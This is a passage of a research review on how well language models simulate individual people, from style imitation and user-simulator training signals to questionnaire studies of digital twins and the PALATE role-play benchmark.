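Fine-tuning has worked best on famous writers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked professionally trained writers and AI models to write short passages in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. Readers compared the passages in blind pairs. When the models had only instructions and examples, readers with a graduate degree in creative writing judged the AI passage closer to the author's style about 29% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors, the figure rose to 74%. The median cost was $81 per author, and the size of an author's output made almost no difference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers.

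The rival passages, though, were all written by human imitators, not by the authors being imitated. The result shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate Margaret Atwood better than a trained writer can, which is easier than passing for Atwood.

Models do worse when they have only a few samples from an everyday writer. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) concluded that prompted models still have trouble imitating such writers. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) repeated the test with six models available in January 2026 and 100 Amazon reviewers. It measured style with a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts by the same person close together. On average, two reviews were 0.20 apart if the same person wrote them and 0.37 apart if different people did. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.26 of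 the person's real reviews.

Most of the models fell short, and detailed instructions about style barely helped. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, largely by copying. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences copied whole from the samples, whereas the reviewers themselves repeated only 58 sentences from one set of their reviews in another. A style score can't distinguish learning how someone writes from copying their sentences, so any test of this kind also needs to check for overlap with the samples.

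The other models had the opposite fault, reusing the reviewers' pet phrases less than the reviewers did. Nearly all the models also did better with people whose own reviews were similar to one another, while having an unusual style made no consistent difference. Gupta and Ishihara had chosen writers for their consistency, so a typical person would probably be harder to imitate. Ruth, the invented librarian, may well write differently to an assistant than to parents.

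### What each training signal rewards

How closely a simulation resembles its subject depends partly on what its training rewards. Researchers have used four signals to train models on examples like Ruth's reply, "can you just write it", to the bulleted list of points for her letter.

**Next-token prediction**, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of each successive word of the real reply. Naous and colleagues trained their user models this way. With unlimited data, the model would produce every possible reply as often as Ruth does, but with limited data, much of what it learns is wording, because each token counts equally. A single "not" may be the only difference between Ruth agreeing and disagreeing with something, yet it affects the training loss about as much as a comma does.

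For **similarity to the true reply**, the model writes its own reply and an LLM judge scores how much of the real reply's content it covers. "Please draft the complete letter rather than an outline" would score well, even though Ruth would never phrase it that way.

**Log-probability of the true reply** can also serve as a reward for reasoning. The model first writes out some thoughts $z$, for instance that the user wanted a finished letter. The reward is the average log-probability of the real reply $y_\star$ after those thoughts:

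$$r_{\text{logprob}} = \frac{1}{|y_\star|}\log p_\theta(y_\star \mid x, u, z)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $u$ is the information the model has about the user, and $|y_\star|$ is the number of tokens in the reply. The reward is the negative logarithm of the perplexity, so it is higher for thoughts that make Ruth's actual words more likely.

**Indistinguishability** measures only whether a judge can tell the model's reply from the real one. The reply "no bullets pls" could get full marks, because Ruth might easily have written it. So could "how long should it be", which sounds like her but accepts the outline she rejected.

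### Training a simulator to pass as its user

Wang and colleagues compared these signals directly. They call their own method Turing-RL, and it uses the last one. An LLM judge reads the user's history and two replies to the same conversation, one real and one generated, and gives a score $s$ from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means that the real reply looks far more like the user's, 4 is a tie, and 7 means that the generated one looks far more like it. The reward is

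$$r_{\text{turing}} = \frac{\min\{s,5\}-1}{6}$$

A tie earns 0.5, and the cap at 5 means that a reply gains nothing by seeming much more authentic than the real one.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was first trained on real messages with supervised fine-tuning. The model then wrote four replies to each conversation, and further training made the replies that scored above the average of the four more likely. The data came from PRISM and from discussions on 14 Reddit forums, with about 1,300 people in each set.

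In the chat tests, one model was shared by everyone. For each person, it read two to four of their earlier conversations and a short description that another model had written from those conversations. It had never trained on the test users, who were 128 PRISM participants and 102 Reddit users from two forums that the researchers had kept out of training. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can pick up a new person's manner from a few pages. It doesn't measure how well a model does after training on a thousand messages from one person.

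In the human test, 360 participants read a user's history and two replies, then picked the reply they thought was real. The table shows how often they chose the model's reply. Each figure is based on 600 choices and has a margin of error of about five points.

| Training | PRISM chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Supervised, then similarity reward | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Supervised, then Turing reward | 0.57 | 0.50 |

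A perfect imitation would score 0.50. On Reddit, the Turing reward closed the gap between supervised and real replies, but the similarity reward did so equally well. On chat, participants already couldn't tell supervised replies from real ones, so there was no gap to close. The score of 0.57 means that participants picked the imitation as the real message slightly more often than they picked the real message.

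Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, object to treating such scores as success. If judges pick the machine as the real person 70% of the time, they are telling the two apart but mislabeling them. Real people write some messages that don't look typical of them, so a model that always writes typical ones will win these contests while being less like a person. The objection also applies at 0.57, though the effect is small.

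Another result from the same experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how well each message fitted the conversation and the user's known behaviour. On chat, Turing-RL's messages scored higher than the users' own. In one of their examples, the real user changes the subject, while every model keeps talking about the assistant's last answer.

The simulated users also rarely said what the real ones had said. On both PRISM and Reddit, Turing-RL's replies scored only a few percent for similarity in content, partly because people can say almost anything in an open conversation. The same model scored 32% on dialogues where users were trying to get a task done. An assistant under test reacts to what its user says, so a simulated conversation may soon become quite different from the real one, even if every message in it sounds right.

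It is also unclear how much the model's ability to convince the judge depends on information specific to the user. The model convinced the judge about as well with only a short description of the user as with her full history. Replacing her history with another participant's would help settle this.

### Training on what the user seems to think

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that models they had trained by next-token prediction copied people's tone well, but wrote too much and often took the opposite side from the real person. In one example, a model learned a user's fondness for emojis but missed the point of the comment.

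Their alternative trains the model to write the reply and also to describe the user's state of mind, which covers belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and manner of communication. For Ruth's reply, a good description would be that she wants a finished letter (goal), rejects the outline (stance) and says so bluntly (communication). An LLM judge scores each description by comparing it with the real reply. When the trained model simulates someone, it reasons about these states before it writes.

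On a benchmark with 26,000 users, a judge scored how closely models' replies matched the content of real replies. Models that described the user's state of mind averaged 13.2 out of 100, those rewarded for the reply alone scored about 10.4, and those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored lowest. Describing the state of mind helped, but every method scored low.

Scoring a model on whether it matches a single reply also penalizes realistic variety. Suppose Ruth would object to a certain kind of answer 70% of the time and accept it otherwise. A model that always objects will match her real reaction 70% of the time, while one that objects as often as she does will match it only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Some of the supervised models' opposite opinions may have come from this variation, though Wu and colleagues don't separate it from error. Always giving the more likely answer is the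 right way to predict a choice, but it makes a simulated person too predictable in conversation.

Wu and colleagues also had people judge imitations of themselves. In this test, 111 people answered questions about their values and style, wrote a response to a Reddit post, and then rated three simulated responses for similarity to their own. The HumanLM response was rated most similar by 41% of participants, against 31% and 28% for the other two models. People know best what they meant by their own responses, so their ratings are better evidence about opinions than a stranger's guess. However, the test covered only one post per person, and the model worked from a short profile rather than years of messages.

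### Why good assistants make poor users

The strongest assistant is often a bad starting model for these projects. In tests by Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three measures of realistic user behaviour and lost on three. In one of the tests, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user would be unlikely to answer her own question. GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role 80% of the time and GPT-4o only 39%, while a small model the team trained on real users did so 94% of the time.

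These mixed results fit Naous and colleagues' later statement that stronger assistants are not necessarily better simulators, but they don't establish the claim in the summary that better assistants make worse simulators. The later statement has also held up with newer models. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and a Qwen model about fifty times larger than their own were hardly more convincing as users than their small model was before training, because they wrote long, hedged messages that sounded like an assistant's.

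Kang and colleagues argue that the fault lies in assistant training itself. A base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't yet become an assistant, has absorbed the writing of millions of people. They treat it as a mixture of personas:

$$p(m \mid c) = \int p(m \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

The probability a language model gives a message is an average of how likely each possible speaker is to write it, weighted by how well that speaker fits the context. Adding a few messages from one person to the context shifts the weight towards speakers like her. Assistant training pushes the model towards one helpful voice whatever the context.

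One study compared seven base models with their assistant versions on five collections of dialogue. The most important difference for testing assistants appeared in a travel-planning task in which each user had a private list of wishes. Real users expressed an average of 0.9 wishes per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and assistant models 2.8 to 6.6. When greeted and asked how they were, a real user and a base model both said they were fine, while the assistant model asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. Part of the gap arises because the model that counted the wishes found them more easily when a simulator quoted its list word for word. Even so, a test of whether an assistant can find out what its user wants will be far too easy if the simulated user announces it in the first message.

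Base models sometimes drift off topic or lose track of what the speaker wanted, so Kang and colleagues also tried a "tandem model", in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant model picks one without changing it. This kept nearly all of the variety and best matched the order in which people make requests and give information. Neither kind of model is good at reproducing the gaps in a person's knowledge. For example, a simulated Ruth may spot an error in the assistant's answer that the real Ruth would have missed.

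The evidence conflicts on how well base models predict human messages without further training. Kang and colleagues found them better than assistants, whereas Naous and colleagues measured a perplexity (lower is better) of 90 for a base model on PRISM users' messages and 40 for its assistant version. Differences in context probably explain much of this conflict. Naous and colleagues included opening messages, which give a base model almost no context to predict from. When both models had a summary of what the user wanted, perplexity was 41 for the base model and 36 for the assistant. Kang and colleagues always supplied at least one earlier message from each side. Both groups favour base models as a starting point for training, and Naous and colleagues got lower perplexity by training from a base model than from an assistant.

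On three of the collections, a base model's messages, taken as a body of text, were almost statistically indistinguishable from human ones. Even this is weak evidence that the model can reproduce a particular person, because a model that impersonated a different person every time would score just as well.

### The same voice with different preferences

Conditioning a model on Ruth's messages shifts it towards people who write like her, and some of those people like bulleted lists. A Turing test is unlikely to expose a simulation that has their tastes instead of hers. Suppose that one in ten of Ruth's messages reveals a preference, and that her simulation copies her style perfectly but gets those preferences right only half the time, no better than chance. A judge who knows her tastes completely will catch the simulation in the 5% of messages that express the wrong preference and have to guess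 on the rest, for an accuracy of 52.5%. With a margin of error of five points, as in the human test of Turing-RL, that result can't be distinguished from the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

A simulation can also be useful for judging what a person would prefer even if it imitates their writing poorly. When Guo compared ways of simulating the volunteer, fine-tuning did better at everyday chat, where style matters most, while systems that looked up relevant old messages did better on questions about the volunteer's opinions and preferences. The comparison used only one person's archive, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Someone may mention only two or three times in ten years that she can't stand being given a list. A search can find those messages when the subject comes up, but in training they are a few examples among many thousands.

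## What questionnaire studies of digital twins found

We can learn only a little about what a person would choose from her messages. Psychologists and marketing researchers test digital twins more directly, by asking a person and her twin the same questions and comparing their answers. Almost all of their twins are prompted personas.

### Two-hour interviews with a thousand Americans

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, heavily revised in 2026). An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances), filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except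 the interview.

In the revised study, Claude Opus 5.5 read a participant's data and answered the survey as that participant. Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled ones in the interview. When the prompt included someone's survey answers, they removed the ones the model had to predict. They also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' data, including those participants' answers to the target questions.

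The first version of the study became known for the figure of 85%, which is a normalised accuracy. This is the twin's accuracy divided by the participant's own consistency over two weeks. If Ruth repeats 80 of 100 answers and her twin matches 72 of them, the twin's normalised accuracy is 72/80, or 90%. The table below applies the calculation to the average figures from the revised study. Its last column uses a stricter formula, which measures how far each method gets from the population baseline to the retest:

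$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{baseline}}{\text{retest}-\text{baseline}}$$

| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Divided by retest | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Prompt with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Prompt with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Prompt with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
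| The same person two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy makes every method look better than it is, since a model with no information about the individual can reach 75%. The stricter measure better reflects how well a twin captures its person. By that measure, the interview closes half the gap, and demographics are barely more useful than guessing the most common answer.

Half the gap is still good evidence that a twin can capture something specific to one person. Park and colleagues also compared their twins with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Twins built from demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person they simulated 61% of the time. When the prompt included interviews and surveys, twins agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person they simulated 73% of the time.

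The participants' manner of speaking contributed very little to the twins' accuracy. When a model condensed the interviews into bullet points and removed the original phrasing, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%, so a twin can predict someone's answers without sounding like them.

Some of the correct answers have little to do with preferences, though. The survey asks about people's circumstances as well as their opinions. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, one participant mentioned being enrolled in school, so a model could infer that the participant probably has no supervisor at work.

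The twins did much worse when participants had money at stake. In the economic games, people decided how much to share with strangers or whether to trust them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins given interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when incentives change.

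Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, and the participants consented to the use of their data only for academic research.

### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Park and colleagues could not publish their interviews, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset for testing twins, *Twin-2K-500*. Over three sessions, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and backgrounds. In a fourth session, they answered 88 of the questions again so that the researchers could measure their consistency. The researchers then gave a model most of a person's answers and had it predict how that person had responded in classic experiments on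 biased judgement. The model was about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the accuracy participants achieved in matching their own earlier answers. This looks similar to Park and colleagues' result.

A Columbia University team that included several of the same researchers then gave the twins a harder test, in the 2026 *Science Advances* study that compared digital twins to funhouse mirrors. The team invited people from the Twin-2K-500 panel back for 19 new studies and registered its plans before collecting the data. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions with each person's earlier answers in its prompt.

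The results appear below as Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) summarise them in *Synthetic Personalities*.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 |

The difference between the first two rows is too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation between the full twins' answers and people's own averaged 0.197, so the twins explained about 4% of the differences between people on a typical question.

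### How a twin can be accurate and still know nobody

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, as a fraction of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible error is 6 points, so a twin that answers 5 when the person answers 6 scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do too.

Suppose five people say how comfortable they would be if an algorithm screened their job applications, and two research teams simulate them.

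| | Real answer | First team's twin | Second team's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Omar | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ines | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Paul | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Mei | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **Accuracy** | | **83%** | **67%** |
| **Correlation** | | **0** | **1** |

The first team's twins are never more than one point off, but they give nearly the same answer for everyone, so their answers don't show who is comfortable with the algorithm. The second team's twins put all five people in the right order but answer two points too low. Their accuracy is therefore 67%, the same as random guessing would average on these answers. Adding two points to every answer would make the second set perfect, but no such shift would correct the first.

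In the Columbia study, twins built from 500 of a person's answers had noticeably higher correlation than twins built from demographics, but the same accuracy. The team concluded that its twins were better at capturing differences between people than at reproducing any one person's answers.

### Five distortions

The Columbia team traced the twins' errors to five tendencies, including too little variety and stereotyping. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Stereotyping showed in the twins with full data, whose answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to those of the people themselves. Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

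The other two distortions would matter most if a twin had to judge an AI assistant. The twins viewed both people and technology more favorably than their human counterparts did. For instance, they were more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted advertising. They were also too rational and too well informed, and did far better than people on questions with a correct answer. A simulated Ruth with these faults might welcome an assistant more readily than the real Ruth would, but judge its mistakes more harshly.

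Richer data may reduce some of these distortions. Park and colleagues compared prompts containing demographics with prompts containing interviews and surveys on eight measures of distortion. The richer prompts closed a median of 53.5% of the gap to real people. They raised the spread of the twins' answers from 70% of the human spread to 87%. Twins with demographics exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 8.2, compared with 4.9 for twins with the richer prompts. The richer prompts did not reduce the twins' excessive rationality in the economic games.

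### Twins against the average answer

None of these scores shows whether a twin beats the population baseline on questions about opinions and judgements. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this by rescoring the twins from four earlier projects. The baseline predicted each person's answer using other participants' average answer to the same question.

| Data | How the researchers made the twins | Twins' accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | Individual differences explained |
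|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia study | GPT-4.1, prompted with 500 answers | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini, prompted with earlier answers | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey | GPT-3, prompted with demographic descriptions | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 210 social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on 170 of them | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was a better predictor than the digital twins in all four cases. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, the twins reached 89.0% of participants' retest accuracy and the average answer reached 92.6%. A twin with a normalised accuracy near 90% can therefore be less accurate than a prediction that ignores the individual.

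This comparison may be unfair to the twins if the aim is to save the cost of a survey, because the baseline uses real answers to the question the twin has to predict, and someone planning a new survey has no such answers. To support a claim about one person, though, a simulation still has to beat the typical answer.

The last column of the table measures that individual part directly. Let $z_{pi}$ be person $p$'s answer to question $i$, let $\hat z_{pi}$ be the twin's answer, and let $\bar z_i$ be the average human answer. Ahn and colleagues subtract the average from both:

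$$d_{pi}=z_{pi}-\bar z_i \qquad \hat d_{pi}=\hat z_{pi}-\bar z_i$$

The score is the squared correlation between $d$ and $\hat d$ across all people and questions. A twin gets credit for predicting that Ruth dislikes hidden fees more than most people do, but not for predicting that most people dislike them.

To estimate how much of this variation is predictable, Ahn and colleagues used the 49 suitable questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. The deviations on the two occasions correlated at 0.61, so under the paper's statistical model, 61% of the variation is stable and the rest is noise. The first version of the paper summarized the problem as 3% of individual variation for the models against 54% for human retests. In the November 2026 revision, the closest figures are the 5.3% and 61% for Twin-2K-500.

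This contrast somewhat overstates the gap, because 61% is the share of the variance that a perfect predictor would explain. A person's earlier answer is noisy, so it explains only 0.61², or about 37%, of the variance in the later one. That is still seven times as much as the twins explained.

Ahn and colleagues then split the stable part in two. Of all the variation, 6.4% comes from some people's tendency to give higher or lower answers overall, and 54.8% comes from people's reactions to particular questions. The twins recovered about a tenth of this larger part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. The twins did much better on ten questions about government policy than on the rest, probably because the prompts contained related information about politics.

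### Flattering correlations and Facebook posts

A twin can achieve a high correlation by answering as a typical person would. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) prompted several models with Twin-2K-500 data. They calculated item-level correlations across people for each question, as in the example with Ruth and Omar, and profile correlations across questions for each person. If nearly everyone agrees that honesty matters and few people enjoy filling in forms, a twin that gives typical answers will have a good profile correlation with nearly everyone.

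The twins' profile correlations were medium to large, but most of their item-level correlations were below 0.30. For about half the tasks, the item-level correlations were indistinguishable from those of random answers. Accuracy was 68 to 72%, consistent with Toubia and colleagues' result.

Zhang and Ma also checked whether the twins shared human biases. The human participants had shown 16 biases, and the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, depending on the model. One task tested whether mentioning a number beforehand would sway guesses about how many African countries there are. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In another task, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but the refusal rates Zhang and Ma report for five of the models were all below 10%.

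All of these twins had questionnaire answers to work from, whereas a simulation trained on someone's messages has to infer their preferences from ordinary writing. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, a person's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as that person. They compared the results with answers drawn from the general population's distribution of scores and with answers the same model gave without any posts.

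Giving the models the posts did not consistently improve their predictions. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait, and often gave central scores to people at the extremes. That can keep the average error low because most people are near the middle, but unusual people matter most in a test of personalisation. If scores on a trait follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.7, a model that always answers 3 will be off by 0.56 on average, but by 1.4 for someone two standard deviations from the mean.

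More text did not reliably help either. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models the personality scores directly, GPT-4 could turn them into consistent questionnaire answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-4 therefore struggled mainly with inferring the traits from the posts. The models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result fits Gwern's suspicion that everyday writing reveals less about a person than answers to good questions do.

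### Will richer data or better models close the gap?

Apart from Park and colleagues' interviews, the best evidence for richer data comes from Kinzinger and Hartmann. They built prompted twins of 500 people from the Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German residents for 41 years. They gave three open-weight models increasing amounts of each person's data and tested them on 183 held-out questions. Accuracy and correlation both rose as the prompts got longer. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59, three times the correlation in the Columbia study.

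The two correlations are hard to compare, because the German twins answered questions from the same survey that supplied their data. The panel covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often narrows down another. The Columbia twins answered questions from new studies, including experiments the researchers had just designed. Users also keep asking assistants for new things, so the Columbia test is probably the closer parallel.

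Extra data also brings diminishing returns. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the panel's questions by how varied people's answers were, and found that the most informative three-quarters provided most of the benefit. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy was still 67.1%, so the remaining fifth provided about three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics.

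How well a twin answers seems to depend more on the relevance of the information it is given than on the amount. Zhang and Ma's twins answered personality questions almost as well from a selection of closely related information as from everything the researchers had on the person, and much worse from demographics alone. Relevance would also explain the results for policy questions in Ahn and colleagues' analysis.

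The Columbia team tested how well its data could predict answers to new questions by training XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on other participants' answers to each question. Even with 650 people and all the background data, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that 500 answers to standard questionnaires contain rather little information about how someone will respond to a new subject. The true limit could be higher, because weak patterns are hard to find with more than 500 answers per person and only 650 people.

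Better models have so far made less difference than one might expect. The Columbia team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither exceeded the correlation of 0.23 that GPT-4.1 reached with its randomness turned off. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o in their earlier analysis. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an earlier version of that study for a normalised accuracy of 0.83 with interviews, and the current figures work out at 0.87. Changes to the analysis may explain part of this small rise.

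Fine-tuning has had mixed results. Two versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500 answers recovered less of people's question-specific reactions than the same models without fine-tuning. In the project with 210 social science experiments, a model fine-tuned on people's responses explained 7.6% of individual differences in the experiments it had trained on. In 40 new experiments it explained 0.7%, less than half as much as GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model in Park and colleagues' study did better than any prompted one, but it had been trained on other people's answers to the same questions used in the test.

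All these fine-tuned models learned from many people, so the results don't show how well an adapter trained only on Ruth's messages would predict her choices. They suggest that training works best when it includes the kind of decision the simulation will make.

### From survey answers to an assistant's answers

Choosing between two answers from an assistant differs from answering a survey, and one difference makes the results above look worse for simulations. Suppose a person $p$ gives answer $A$ a rating made up of four parts:

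$$z_{pA}=\mu_A+a_p+g_{pA}+\varepsilon_{pA}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the average person's rating of the answer, $a_p$ is how generous this person's ratings are in general, $g_{pA}$ is her particular reaction to this answer, and $\varepsilon_{pA}$ is noise. When she compares two answers, her generosity applies to both and cancels out:

$$z_{pA}-z_{pB}=(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(g_{pA}-g_{pB})+(\varepsilon_{pA}-\varepsilon_{pB})$$

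Ahn and colleagues found that digital twins predicted the general level of a person's answers better than her reactions to specific questions. The general level doesn't help a simulated judge choose between two answers, because it shifts the person's ratings of both equally. Apart from noise, her choice depends on which answer most people prefer and on her particular reactions to the two answers, so the judge needs to predict those reactions.

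Choices between AI answers also give a simulation less consistency to capture than survey answers do. Park and colleagues' participants gave the same survey answer 79.5% of the time after two weeks, while repeated choices between AI answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched 68% of the time. Choosing an answer to use may also be less like stating an opinion than like playing the economic games, where rich personal data did not help.

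Other differences favour simulations. Survey questions cover many unrelated subjects, so a person's view of hidden fees is a poor guide to her taste in apartments. A user's preferences about an assistant's answers may carry over better from one request to the next. If Ruth dislikes bulleted lists in letters, she may well dislike them in emails and summaries too, so a few of her past choices could reveal a preference that affects hundreds of later ones. The Columbia twins also had above-average correlations on questions about people's dealings with technology, although they did worse than average when rating things as good or bad.

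Survey results can't show which of these differences matters more. Finding out would take a study like PRISM-X, in which real and simulated people judge the same AI models. For a single user such as Ruth, a researcher could start by putting 50 of her 100 choices into the simulation's prompt and testing it on the other 50. With so few test pairs, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so a convincing result would need several hundred choices from Ruth or the same experiment with many people.

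## Experiments that test assistants on simulated users

Several research groups have gone beyond questionnaires and let AI systems talk to simulated users. The closest match to Ruth's test is PALATE, a benchmark Zhu and colleagues published in July 2026. They built simulations of five real people, had them chat freely with 16 AI systems, and scored the conversations by each person's tastes. The systems were role-playing agents, which play a fictional character for entertainment or companionship, so pleasing the user meant giving them an enjoyable story.

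### How PALATE works

The five volunteers chatted with characters of their choice and rated each reply from 1 to 5, about 1,000 replies per person. DeepSeek V4 Flash played every character. Zhu and colleagues set aside whole conversations, about a quarter of the data, and used the rest to train one LoRA adapter per volunteer for an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The simulator is prompted to write this user's next message, or a marker if the user would leave the chat. The prompt doesn't name or describe the volunteer, so anything specific to the person has to come from the training or the conversation so far.

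In a separate part of the system, a language model read 50 rated replies for each volunteer, along with the volunteer's reactions to them, and wrote a personal scoring guide called a personal rubric. One volunteer's rubric rewards concrete progress and characters who take the initiative, while another's rewards awkward restraint and warmth that grows slowly through actions. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, applies the rubric to new conversations. It reads each reply together with the simulated user's next message, estimates the probability of each rating from 1 to 5, and reports the expected rating.

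PALATE therefore has separate behaviour and preference models, which was probably wise. In their video-call experiment, Ye and colleagues first had personas with a speech-trained adapter rate their own calls. Ratings from repeated simulations of the same call barely agreed (0.09 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.51 for personas without the adapter. Agreement improved when the unmodified model rated the same calls, but it didn't fully recover.

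Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the conversations needed to be live. Most earlier role-play benchmarks give every system the same unfinished conversation to continue. They took five real conversations, kept the user's messages and the plot, and rewrote the character's earlier lines in either better or worse prose. Four systems then continued both versions. Their replies averaged 4.64 out of 5 after the better lines and 4.30 after the worse ones. The gap was 0.10 for GPT-5.1 and 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the prose in a prewritten conversation can change how systems compare.

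The judge might have scored some replies higher only because the prose around them was better. To check, the team showed it the same replies with the histories swapped. On average, a reply scored slightly lower after the better history, so the systems had written better replies when they had better text to continue. An assistant that takes over another assistant's conversation with Ruth would likewise inherit that assistant's habits and Ruth's complaints about them.

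### How well the simulations match the volunteers

For each held-out message, an LLM judge compared the real message with a simulated one, given examples of the volunteer's writing and the conversation so far. The judge picked the simulated message as the real one 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For the best prompted persona, which had a profile based on 50 of the volunteer's exchanges, the rate was 24%.

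The two figures come from different base models, since the prompted personas ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and the fine-tuned simulations ran on Qwen. Training clearly made a large difference to Qwen, which fooled the judge only 0.2% of the time without it. But Zhu and colleagues don't report how untrained Qwen would have done with the profile, so the gap between 24% and 56% can't be credited to fine-tuning alone. They also report no swap test, so some of the success may come from writing like any real role-play user, which an adapter trained on another volunteer might do just as well. The comparison left out empty replies, so it doesn't show whether the simulations leave a chat when their volunteers would.

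Zhu and colleagues gave the personal rubrics a harder test. They took pairs of replies that the volunteer had rated differently in the same held-out conversation, and checked whether the judge ranked each pair in the same order as the volunteer. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the judge used | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 | Volunteer 3 | Volunteer 4 | Volunteer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
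| Personal rubric and next message | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.526 | 0.613 |
| Personal rubric only | 0.494 | 0.524 | 0.658 | 0.585 | 0.494 | 0.551 |
| Generic rubric and next message | 0.455 | 0.556 | 0.479 | 0.621 | 0.427 | 0.507 |
| Generic rubric only | 0.410 | 0.574 | 0.421 | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.480 |

The personal rubric was useful for volunteers 3 and 4. For the other three it was barely better than guessing, and for volunteer 2 the generic rubric did better. The 20,477 pairs came from only 1,206 replies, so the figures are less certain than they would be with that many independent pairs.

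The best average, 0.613, also depends on the judge reading what the real volunteer wrote next. In the benchmark, the judge reads the simulation's next message instead, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how much that message reveals about the volunteer's satisfaction. If it reveals nothing, 0.551 is a better estimate of the judge's accuracy.

Two comparisons are missing. Scoring volunteer 3's conversations with volunteer 4's rubric would show whether the rubrics capture individual taste or just what role-play users tend to like. Having the volunteers rate some replies again would show how consistent their own ratings are. Without the ceiling this sets, it is hard to say how good 0.613 is.

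If an assistant predicted the rubric's choices better than chance, only about 23% of its advantage over chance would carry over to predicting the volunteer's own choices (2 × 0.613 − 1 ≈ 0.23), assuming independent errors. Comparing whole systems is easier because PALATE averages 40 scored replies for each system and volunteer, so random errors partly cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, so a rubric that gives too much weight to restraint will favour restrained systems however many replies the judge reads.

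### Which system suits which volunteer

Each simulated volunteer had twenty conversations with each system, two for each of ten characters. No system came first for all five volunteers.
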